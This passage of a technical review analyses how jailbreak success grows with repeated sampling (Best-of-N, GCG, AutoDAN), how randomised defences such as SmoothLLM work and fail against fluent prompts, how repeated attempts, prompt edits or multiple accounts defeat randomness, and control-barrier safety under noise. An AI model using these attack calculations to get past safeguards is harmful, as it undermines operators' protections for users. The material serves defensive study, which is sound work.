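Call that value p̂, and suppose the share of requests with P above p̂(1 − ε) is about c·ε^ν when ε is small. A small ν means many requests are nearly as safe as the safest one. The law follows in three steps.

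1. Write P as p̂(1 − ε). Then P^k is p̂^k · (1 − ε)^k, which is close to p̂^k · exp(−kε) for small ε.
2. The density of ε near 0 is cν·ε^(ν−1). Averaging exp(−kε) with this density gives c·Γ(ν + 1)·k^(−ν), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.
3. Multiplying the two parts gives 1 − Π_k ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1) · p̂^k · k^(−ν).

If p̂ is 1, the factor p̂^k disappears and the unbroken share falls as a power of k. With ν = 0.3 and the constant set to 1, the share is 0.50 after 10 answers, 0.25 after 100 and 0.13 after 1,000. If p̂ is 0.9, the share falls much faster, because every request has at least a 10% chance of a harmful answer on each draw. It is 0.17 after 10 answers and below 1 in 100,000 after 100.

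Halder and colleagues argue that a strong enough attack moves a model from the first regime to the second. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, had P at or very near 1 without an attack. With a GCG string appended, the largest P was about 0.9. In the two-choice example, a request with a logit gap of 15 in favour of refusal gets a compliant answer about once in 3.3 million draws at T = 1. A string that narrowed every gap by 8 would leave this one at 7, which gives a compliant answer about once in 1,100 draws. To give even the safest request a harm probability of 0.1, the string must reduce the largest gap to about 2.2. Unless the gaps were never very large, it must therefore narrow the large ones more than the small ones.

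They saw the faster, exponential growth on several open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, both with GCG and with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts. On a stronger model, growth still followed a power law under attack. They call this model GPT-Turbo-4.5, but their list of attacked models includes GPT-Turbo-3.5 and GPT-4 instead, so it is unclear which they mean. They also built a simplified model of text generation based on spin glasses, physical systems with many competing low-energy states. In this model, a weak push towards the unsafe states produces power-law growth, and a strong push produces exponential growth.

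Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests, with parameters a and b. E[P^k] then falls as k^(−a) for large k, which is the case p̂ = 1 with ν = a. They used 100 samples per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 samples, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

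### A formula for both budgets and the temperature

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and the exponential regime. His starting point is a formula for the harm probability of one augmented version of a request:

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

The formula comes from the physics of how heat helps particles escape over a barrier. The number α measures the request's baseline safety, and η, which is always positive, belongs to the augmented version. Each new augmentation draws a new η from an exponential distribution whose rate β also depends on the request.

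Temperature divides only η. In the two-choice example, the harm probability is close to exp(−Δ/T) when the gap Δ is large, so η behaves like a logit gap that each augmentation redraws. The factor exp(−α) is an additional obstacle that changing the temperature doesn't affect. Averaging over η gives the mean harm probability of a request's augmented versions, when α is positive:

E[p] = exp(−α) · βT / (1 + βT)

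Five numbers then describe a model: the mean and spread of α across requests, the mean and spread of log β, and the correlation between α and log β. Biroli fitted them for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, drawing up to 300 answers to each of up to 100 versions of a request. He mostly made these versions by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, which only someone with the weights can do. On one model he also tried changing characters in the text, as in Best-of-N, and the same formula fitted with different values for the five numbers.

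For two Qwen models, he used a fit to the first 100 versions to predict what share of 400 requests would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for a Beta distribution like that of Feng and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because the unbroken share does not fall with a constant exponent, as it would under a power law. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent was 0.33 at 30 versions, 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. A rising exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the easiest models.

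The formula also shows when it helps to draw several answers to the same version. Since η is positive, p never exceeds exp(−α), which is about 0.16 for a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The best versions have usually produced a harmful answer after about six draws, so further draws add little. If every answer takes the same compute, drawing one per version is still best, as in the earlier table. But a server can process a prompt once and then write several answers to it. Biroli calculates that if processing the prompt takes as much compute as writing one answer, the best number is about four answers per version.

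#### What happens near temperature 0

As T falls to 0, η/T grows without limit and p goes to 0 for every version, for any α. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the mean harm probability is about 0.047 at T = 1 and 1 in 1,500 at T = 0.01. An attacker with 10,000 versions would still succeed at T = 0.01, but under greedy decoding the formula gives a success probability of 0 for any N.

This doesn't match the experiments. Best-of-N lost between 0.7 and 27.7 points at temperature 0, and Vega and colleagues' random changes worked under greedy decoding. Some augmented prompts evidently behave like the chosen prompt in the two-choice example, whose probability of harm rises as the temperature falls. Biroli's formula excludes such prompts because η is never negative, so p can only fall as the temperature drops.

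His tests don't cover the range where this matters. He fitted the formula at T = 1 and checked it at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, on one model with 3 billion parameters and 100 requests. Its errors at those four temperatures were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version that also divides α by the temperature. The formula describes moderate temperatures reasonably well for that model, but it is a poor guide to what an operator gains by switching sampling off.

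#### Small test sets and the exponential regime

Biroli thinks the exponential regime that Halder and colleagues reported comes from testing on too few requests. With a finite set, the share of requests still unbroken is an average of finitely many exponentials, one per request. After enough attempts, only the hardest request contributes noticeably, so the share falls as a pure exponential. In his data, the share followed his law up to about the number of attempts needed to break the hardest request, then fell below it. When he kept only a random subset of the requests, the drop came earlier.

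The mathematical point holds for any finite test set, since a softmax sampler gives every request some chance of a harmful answer. But when Halder and colleagues compared attacked and unattacked models on the same kind of test set, the exponential drop came much sooner with the attack. Dataset size can't explain that difference, but a lower p̂ can. A larger set might still include requests that the attack string hardly affects, which would bring p̂ back towards 1. Biroli didn't test this, and he says his framework doesn't cover attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN.

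The choice of judge complicates Biroli's evidence. He scored most of the answers with Granite Guardian, a small model that labels harmful content, and used a stricter HarmBench classifier as a check. On the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. He then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. He judged only 14% of the answers Granite flagged to be harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged.

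Granite's errors were worst on the hardest requests, which matter most for the exponential regime. Of the 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests that only Granite had flagged, 2 were actually harmful. With Granite as the judge, the curve for this model broke away at about 100 attempts, so that point mostly reflects how often Granite wrongly flags answers to the hardest requests. With the stricter judge, the curve had not broken away by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law puts the point at about 20,000. The law still predicted the unbroken share well with either judge.

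Biroli also found that 3 of 96 answers that both judges had passed were harmful. At that rate, about 120,000 of the 3.8 million answers in that group would be harmful, compared with about 29,000 among those that at least one judge had flagged. The 120,000 estimate is based on three harmful answers, and its 95% interval is roughly 40,000 to 340,000. Even so, the judges probably missed more harmful answers than they caught, so the success rates could be too low for typical requests and too high for the hardest ones.

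## Randomness as a defence against chosen prompts

Random changes to a prompt, which attackers use to find a version that works, can also break a prompt that already works. The GCG attack appends a string of characters to a harmful request and tunes that string to one exact computation. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these strings are fragile. The strings succeeded on 98% of requests to the open model Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, but on fewer than 1% after a tenth of their characters were randomly replaced.

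### Perturb, answer and vote

SmoothLLM wraps around a model without changing its weights. For each incoming prompt, it goes through four steps.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defence doesn't know where an attack string might be.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
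4. If more than half the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise return one of the others.

Some judges only check for refusal phrases, so they mark ordinary helpful answers as jailbreaks too. A defence that blocked every marked answer would be useless, so it can make sense to return an answer that the judge has marked as a jailbreak.

The vote exaggerates whatever the copies mostly do. Suppose each of ten copies has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the defence fails when six or more do. It fails about once in 6,800 prompts for p = 0.1, 4.7% of the time for p = 0.3, and 85% of the time for p = 0.7. Voting therefore works well against unlucky draws. An attacker who relies on a 10% chance per answer has an even chance of success after seven tries without the defence and after about 4,700 with it. But the vote makes a harmful answer more likely when a prompt survives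 the noise most of the time.

### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for attack strings that are "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the string's characters have changed. The defence then works on one copy if the random changes hit the string at least k times. For a prompt of m characters, of which m_S belong to the attack string and M get changed, the probability of this is

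α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k up to the smaller of M and m_S

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (This ignores the small chance that a random replacement is the same character as before.) The vote succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless, which has probability Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

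The Llama 2 prompts in the tests averaged 168 characters, with 95 in the attack string. With k = 5 and ten copies, changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string, so α is about 0.99 and the vote almost never fails. Changing 5% alters eight characters, α falls to about 0.50, and the vote stops the attack only about 62% of the time.

SmoothLLM with swapped characters and more than six copies cut GCG's success rate below 1% on both models. On Vicuna, two copies cut it from 98% to 13.9%. The defence requires the model to write an answer for every copy, and the noise also hurts ordinary use. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% of characters changed and 20 copies. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids much of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever at least one copy is harmless.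 Read literally, that rule would give a GCG attacker the undefended answer, so the description may contain an error.

They also tested an attack designed for the defence. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so they optimised strings against a differentiable stand-in and then tried them on SmoothLLM. These strings did no better than ordinary ones. This is fairly weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists attacks designed for it, because a better stand-in might have produced better strings. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe a defence for image classifiers that randomly transformed each image and seemed to resist the best attacks at the time. Later attackers beat it by applying the same random transformations during their search.

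Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found evidence against the k-unstable assumption. As they changed more characters in attack strings for Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate fell gradually and didn't reach zero at any k. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 gives a success rate of about 4% after six changed characters and levels off at 1.3%, and another levels off at 4.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed, which multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, they calculate that ten copies are typically enough to stop an attack 95% of the time.

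That calculation holds only if every attack string meets the condition, but the curves are averages over many strings. If one string in twenty survives any amount of noise and the other nineteen always fail, the average success rate is also 5%. The vote would then never stop the surviving string, however many copies it used. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and one who did would look for a string that survives.

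Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove a bound that covers any defence of this kind. The vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ε = 0.05, this requires α to be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. They call the bound tight, but the exact binomial sum shows that 0.70 is enough with ten copies. Either way, extra copies help only if α is above one half. Their own defence adds noise to each copy, then rewrites it as fluent text before the model answers. To show that enough noise pushes α over the threshold, they assume that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of noise, which is another form of the fragility assumption.

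### Prompts that survive the noise

Many jailbreaks are fluent stories or role-plays, which still make sense with a few wrong letters. Robey and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2023, when SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are readable, on Vicuna and GPT-4. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM against 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They took most of the prompts from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and ran SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of characters changed.

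They also tested two defences similar to SmoothLLM that vote over reworded copies of the prompt. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the words and has the model fill them in. The other, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites each copy. Even without a defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, so most of the successful attacks were on the other two.

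| Attack success rate | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| Average of six models | 13.3% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

None of the three helped both vulnerable models. Pratap and colleagues argue that rewriting can't remove an attack whose harm lies in its meaning. A model that fills the gaps in a role-play prompt will restore the role-play.

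Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's noise made Phi-4 worse by disturbing the surface wording that its refusals depend on. Voting alone could raise a success rate by at most about a quarter, from 24% to about 30%, so if the increase is real, the noise itself must have made some prompts more effective. This is plausible, since the Best-of-N attack also scrambles characters. But the increase has a p-value of about 0.03, and with 30 combinations of model and defence in the study, one result that strong could easily be chance. The evidence that SmoothLLM gave little protection is stronger. The study used existing prompts unchanged, so an attacker who searched for prompts that survive the noise could do better still.

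### Why a mixed strategy can beat a fixed one

Randomness can also protect a system without damaging the prompt, by leaving the attacker unsure which system will receive it. Suppose an operator has two versions of a model, A and B, and an attacker has one prompt that beats only A and another that beats only B. If the operator always runs A, the attacker always succeeds. If the operator tosses a fair coin for each request, either prompt succeeds half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin. In game theory, this kind of random choice among fixed strategies is called a mixed strategy. The advantage disappears if the attacker finds a prompt that beats both versions.

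Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study classifiers that sort inputs, such as images, into two classes, where an attacker may shift each input by a small amount. For any fixed classifier, they train a second one to do as well as possible against the best attack on the first. They prove that choosing between the two at random, with suitable probabilities, gives a strictly lower worst-case error than using the first alone.

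Their toy example shows where the gain comes from. An attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Moving its boundary prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Choosing between the two classifiers at random, with equal probability, makes six of the original eight attacks succeed only half the time, which removes three expected successes. It also adds three new attacks that succeed half the time, for an expected total of 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

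On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their mixture classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was 80% and the single classifier's was 83%. The 55% is an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker is penalised for altering inputs and doesn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that approximate equilibria then always exist. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) states that the defender's equilibrium mixture minimises the greatest loss an attacker can cause, whether or not the attacker is rational.

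All of these results average over the defender's random choice, which is the right measure only if the attacker must choose an input before the draw and can't try again. Mixing also works only if the versions fail on different prompts. Attackers already reuse prompts from open language models against closed ones, so two versions of the same model probably share many weaknesses.

### The attacker who tries again

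In the coin-toss example, an attacker who sends the prompt for A five times gets through with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 0.97. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a defence draws fresh noise for each attempt and handles an attack correctly with probability p, it handles k attempts in a row correctly with probability p^k. If it draws its noise once and keeps it, that probability stays at p on average, however often the attacker repeats the attack. Since p^k is never larger than p, fresh noise never does better than fixed noise against repetition.

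Suppose a defence blocks a working prompt 90% of the time, independently on each try. The attacker gets through within k tries with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 0.52 for seven tries and 0.90 for 22. If the defence blocked 99% of attempts, the attacker would need 230 tries to reach 0.90, and if it blocked 99.9%, about 2,300. Each tenfold cut in the share of attempts that get through means the attacker needs only about ten times as many tries, which a script can send with little effort.

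Randomised smoothing, the image-classifier method that inspired SmoothLLM, adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on this method by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. The version with fresh noise was less robust to repetition than the version with fixed noise in every case, including votes over 100 copies, the number used in the original method.

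Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to break for an attacker with full access to the classifier. It made no difference to randomised smoothing once the vote used about five copies, and results for a second defence were nearly identical with fixed and random noise. A third defence, which cleans each image with a diffusion model, classified 88% of images correctly with random noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can, although the third defence did need some variety. They also note that a fixed seed known to the attacker invalidates the mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing.

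These experiments used image classifiers, but the same calculation for repeated attempts applies to any defence whose random draws are independent. Randomness still hinders attackers who search by sending queries, because it makes the feedback unreliable. Repeating queries can partly overcome this. In a simulation in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker who sent each probe several times and discarded probes with inconsistent replies raised its attack rate by 16.7%.

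### Fresh noise or fixed noise

An operator can draw new randomness for every request, or draw it once and reuse it. Suppose the defence picks one of many variants of the system, each working prompt gets past a random 10% of them, and light edits to a prompt don't change which ones. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| When the operator draws the variant | Same prompt 22 times, one account | 22 light edits, one account | Same prompt from 22 accounts | 22 unrelated working prompts, one account |
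|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every request | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Once per exact prompt text | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Once per account | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Once for everyone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the random draw is tied to the prompt text, an attacker can get a new draw by adding a comma. A draw tied to the account is only as strong as the checks that stop people from opening many accounts. A single draw for everyone resists every kind of repetition, but an attacker who keeps finding new prompts will still get through.

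The designs also differ in whether a prompt that works for one person works for others. If 1,000 people each send the same prompt once, and it has a 10% chance of success, about 100 succeed if the operator makes a separate draw for each request or account. With one draw for everyone, the expected number is the same, but either all 1,000 succeed or none do. A prompt that gets past a deterministic system keeps working for anyone who copies it until the operator changes something, as some of the successful Best-of-N prompts did at temperature 0.

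A prompt's reliability matters less to someone who wants a single dangerous answer, which they can save, than to someone who wants to control a deployed system repeatedly. If fresh noise blocked a working prompt 90% of the time, nine in ten testers who tried it once would also miss the vulnerability.

Limits on attempts reduce the attacker's k. If the operator suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the attacker's chance per account falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or 0.27, and reaching a 0.90 chance takes about eight accounts. But if the defence also wrongly blocks one ordinary request in 100, a typical innocent user would be suspended after about 300 requests.

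An operator can also keep the benefit of a vote without drawing fresh noise each time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a classifier that makes t random draws in advance and takes the majority over them for every input. With high probability, this fixed classifier performs nearly as well against an attacker as the random one, provided t grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. That logarithm is only about 111 for the 10^48 possible ten-token prompts in Falcon's vocabulary, and it grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Once the draws are fixed, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt, but a prompt that beats most of the possible draws will also beat the fixed majority.

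## Safety under unbounded noise in control theory

A randomised defence has some chance of failing on every attempt, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. Control theorists have studied the same problem in robots and vehicles, where randomness from wind, uneven ground and imprecise sensors is unavoidable.

### A state, an input and a disturbance

The state x_k describes the system at step k, for example the position and speed of a robot. The controller reads the state and chooses an input u_k, such as a motor command. A disturbance d_k, which the controller doesn't choose, also acts on the system. Together they determine the next state:

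x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, d_k)

The safe set contains all acceptable states. Control theorists usually describe it with a barrier function b(x), which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) simulate a four-legged robot on a path 1 metre wide. Their barrier function is 0.25 − y², where y is the robot's distance from the centre line in metres.

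Without disturbances, a controller can stay safe by choosing inputs for which the barrier function b satisfies b(x_{k+1}) ≥ α·b(x_k), with α between 0 and 1. The barrier function can then shrink at each step, but it never becomes negative.

A controller can also keep a system safe forever if the disturbances are bounded. Suppose x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + d_k, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and |d_k| ≤ 0.5. If the controller always chooses u_k = −x_k, the next state equals d_k, which is within 0.5 of zero.

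### Why every step carries a risk

If the disturbance is instead Gaussian noise w with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, the same controller gives x_{k+1} = w, and the state leaves the safe set when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in either direction. The probability of this is about 0.00006 at each step. The formula for repeated-draw risk gives a chance of about 0.47 of at least one exit over 10,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes.

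No other input does better, because u_k changes the mean of the next state but not its variance. If the controller aimed for 0.25 instead of 0, one edge of the safe set would be three standard deviations away, and the exit chance would rise to 0.00135 a step, about 21 times as high.

The argument extends to any bounded safe set with independent, identically distributed noise that has unbounded support and adds to the state. At each step, the system stays inside only if the noise lands in a window the size of the safe set. The controller chooses the window's position, but there is some p > 0 such that the noise misses the window with probability at least p at every position. The chance of staying inside for K steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^K, which tends to 0 as K grows. Almost-sure safety, meaning staying inside with probability 1, is impossible, and the system eventually leaves with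 probability 1.

The expected time until a system leaves its safe set depends heavily on the size of the noise. In an example from *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024), the safe set is |x| < 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, even the best controller has at least a 30% chance of failing at each step. If the standard deviation is 0.125, that chance is about 10^−15, and at ten steps a second the expected time to failure is about 2.5 million years. That figure assumes that the noise is still Gaussian eight standard deviations from its mean, which no practical test could confirm.

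### Bounds over a limited time

Since certainty isn't available, control theorists bound the K-step exit probability, the chance that the system leaves the safe set within K steps. The standard method builds on work by Harold Kushner in the 1960s. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues state a short version of the result. Suppose b never exceeds some positive number M, and the controller ensures at every step that

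E[b(x_{k+1})] ≥ α · b(x_k)

where E is the average over the noise, given everything that has happened so far, and α is between 0 and 1. Then

K-step exit probability ≤ 1 − α^K · b(x_0)/M

The proof has four steps.

1. Define W_k = M·α^(−K) − α^(−k)·b(x_k). This is never negative for k up to K, because b is at most M and α^(−k) is at most α^(−K).
2. On average, b shrinks by at most a factor of α at each step, and the factor α^(−k) compensates for this. The expected next value of W is therefore no higher than its current value. A quantity with this property is a supermartingale, like the wealth of a gambler whose games are fair or unfavourable.
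3. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at W_0 has a chance of at most W_0/λ of ever rising above λ. For example, a gambler who starts with £10 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever having more than £100.
4. If the system leaves the safe set, b is negative and W_k is above M·α^(−K). Using that value for λ gives the bound.

The bound requires a known starting state, an upper limit on b, and a controller that satisfies the condition on the average, but the noise need not be bounded or Gaussian. The 2023 version by Cosner and colleagues adds a constant to the condition and also bounds the chance of leaving a somewhat larger set.

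In the scalar example with standard deviation 0.25, take b(x) = 1 − x², so M = 1, and start at x = 0. If the control cancels the state, the average of b at the next step is 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, so the condition holds with α = 0.9375. The bound on the exit chance is then 0.0625 for one step, about 1,000 times the true value. For ten steps the bound is 0.48, while the true chance is 0.0006.

The bound is this loose because it uses only the average of b, so it has to hold for every kind of noise with the same average. Noise that is 0 about 93.75% of the time and otherwise jumps just past 1 or −1 has almost the same variance as the Gaussian noise, but it makes the system leave the safe set at almost exactly the rate the bound allows.

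More information about the noise gives tighter bounds. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, keep the Gaussian noise but apply the supermartingale argument to a function of b that rises more steeply towards the edge. In the scalar example, x^16 is a good choice, since it is tiny near the centre and reaches 1 at the edge. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, bound the exit chance at each step, and one of their conditions uses the mean and variance of b. Applied to the scalar example, the methods give these results:

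| Information about the noise | Bound for one step | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of b | 0.0625 | 0.998 |
| Average and variance of b | 0.0088 | 0.59 |
| Average of x^16 | 0.00047 | 0.047 |
| Full Gaussian distribution (exact) | 0.00006 | 0.0063 |

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's. This requires limits on the variance of the barrier function b at each step and on how far b can fall below its expected value in one step, but b no longer needs an upper limit. That helps with obstacle avoidance, where the natural barrier function is the distance to the obstacle and can be arbitrarily large.

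Suppose a barrier function b, which is negative outside the safe set, starts at 5, never exceeds 10, and doesn't fall on average at any of 100 steps. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of leaving the safe set at 0.5, however small the noise. If b can fall at most 1 below its expected value in a step and has a one-step standard deviation of 0.2, Freedman's inequality lowers the bound to 0.10. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.003. Gaussian noise generally violates the limit on one-step falls, so an engineer who uses Freedman's inequality has to argue that the real disturbances have a maximum size.

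#### A risk budget for each step

Mestres and colleagues ask for a controller that, from any safe state, makes b(x_{k+1}) at least α·b(x_k) with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance of staying safe for H steps is then at least (1 − δ)^H. To keep the total risk below ε, it is enough to have

δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H)

For a total risk of 1% over 10,000 steps, δ has to be about one in a million. In the scalar example, reducing the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.2 achieves this and lowers the chance of exit over 10,000 steps from 47% to about 0.6%.

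An engineer who doesn't know the noise distribution can estimate it from recorded disturbances, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence. Mestres and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot crossing a sloping, slippery course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide. A controller that ignored the disturbances left the course repeatedly, while one that used data from 5,000 recorded steps stayed on it in four of five runs, though five runs are too few to check a probability.

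In simulations, the share of unsafe runs was far below what the theory allowed. The conditions are also so cautious that no input satisfies them above a certain noise level. The condition based only on the average of b became impossible to satisfy at a standard deviation of 0.03, and the one that also used the variance became impossible at 0.16.

### When unbounded noise is survivable

Mestres and colleagues state that a system cannot stay safe forever whenever the disturbance has unbounded support. This claim is too broad for the general system F(x_k, u_k, d_k), because the argument requires the probability of leaving the safe set to stay above some positive minimum at every step. If that probability falls fast enough, its sum over all steps can stay small, and so can the probability of ever leaving.

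When the safe set is unbounded, a controller may be able to keep a system safe forever with high probability, even under unbounded noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, every state above 0 is safe, and the controller can move the state as far as it likes. It can aim four standard deviations above 0 at the first step, five at the second, six at the third, and so on. The chance of ever leaving the safe set is then about 0.00003.

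Noise that fades near the centre can have the same effect in a bounded set. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that the risk over an unlimited time can stay below a chosen level if the average squared size of the state shrinks exponentially. For example, let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1 and let x_{k+1} = 0.5·x_k·w, starting at 0.1, where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise is unbounded, but it multiplies a state that is shrinking towards 0, and the average of x² falls to a quarter at each step. The chance that |x| exceeds 1 at a given step is at most the average of x² at that step, so the total risk over all steps is at most 1 in 300. This is still weaker than almost-sure safety, which allows no such risk.

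### Certainty in continuous time

A controller that acts at every instant has a further advantage. Theorists often model noise in continuous time as Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. Brownian motion has no jumps, so the state must reach the edge of the safe set before crossing it, and a controller that pushes hard enough near the edge might always keep the state inside.

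In 2021 Andrew Clark published a theorem that seemed to guarantee almost-sure safety under a mild condition on a "zero" barrier function b, which equals zero at the edge of the safe set. The expected rate of change of b had to be at least −b. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the theorem with a simple example. Let the state be Brownian motion with no control, and let the safe set be x ≥ 0 with b(x) = x. The expected rate of change of b is 0, which is at least −x everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of reaching 0 within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100.

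Clark's proof divided time at the moments when b crossed a fixed level and showed by induction that the required property held on each interval between crossings. It assumed that these intervals covered all of time. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after touching it, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction never gets past that moment. In *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, Clark (2025) agreed that the theorem was incorrect.

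Almost-sure safety does hold for reciprocal barrier functions, a stricter kind that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as 1/b. So and colleagues give a new proof of this, and Clark's reply corrects a proof from his 2021 paper. The condition limits how fast 1/b may grow on average, which forces the controller to push harder and harder as the state nears the edge.

Even a push that grows without limit near the edge can fail to keep the state from reaching it if the push grows too slowly. Let b be the distance to the edge, let the noise have constant strength 1, and let the push away from the edge be γ/b^p, where γ is positive. So and colleagues show that the state reaches the edge with positive probability if p is below 1, and never reaches it if p is above 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2. A push of 1/√b is therefore too weak, although it reaches 100 at a distance of 0.0001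 and grows without limit closer in. A push of 1/b, which reaches 10,000 at that distance, is strong enough.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives sufficient conditions for almost-sure safety in continuous time, and a version for estimating the probability of staying safe.

Real controllers can't meet the conditions for certainty. They read their sensors at intervals and hold each command until the next reading. Between readings, the noise adds up to a Gaussian disturbance that the controller can't yet correct, so the discrete-time problem returns. Motors also have a maximum force, so the push can't keep growing as the system nears the edge of the safe region.

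### Disturbances chosen by an opponent

Worst-case analysis does not use probability. The engineer specifies a set of possible disturbances and assumes that an opponent can pick any of them at every step, after seeing the control input. The controller is safe only if its control input keeps the system inside the safe set for every disturbance the engineer specified.

In the earlier system x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + d_k, with safe set |x| ≤ 1, suppose the opponent can choose any d_k between −D and D. If D is at most 1, a controller that cancels the state keeps it safe no matter how many times the opponent tries. If D is larger than 1, the opponent can force the state out in one step. If the controller's input can't exceed U in size, safety also requires U to be at least D, because otherwise an opponent who keeps pushing in one direction will eventually force the state out.

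Worst-case guarantees can be far too pessimistic about random disturbances. Cosner and colleagues compare worst-case and probabilistic guarantees on the system x_{k+1} = 0.99·x_k + d_k, where d_k is random with mean 0, never exceeds 1 in size and has a variance of at most 1/3. An opponent who chose −1 at every step would drive the state from 0 to about −98 within 400 steps, so the worst-case guarantee is only that the state stays above −100. Random disturbances mostly cancel out, so the state's long-run standard deviation is at most about 4.1. The Freedman bound, which uses the variance, comes much closer to the simulated failure rates than the worst-case guarantee does.

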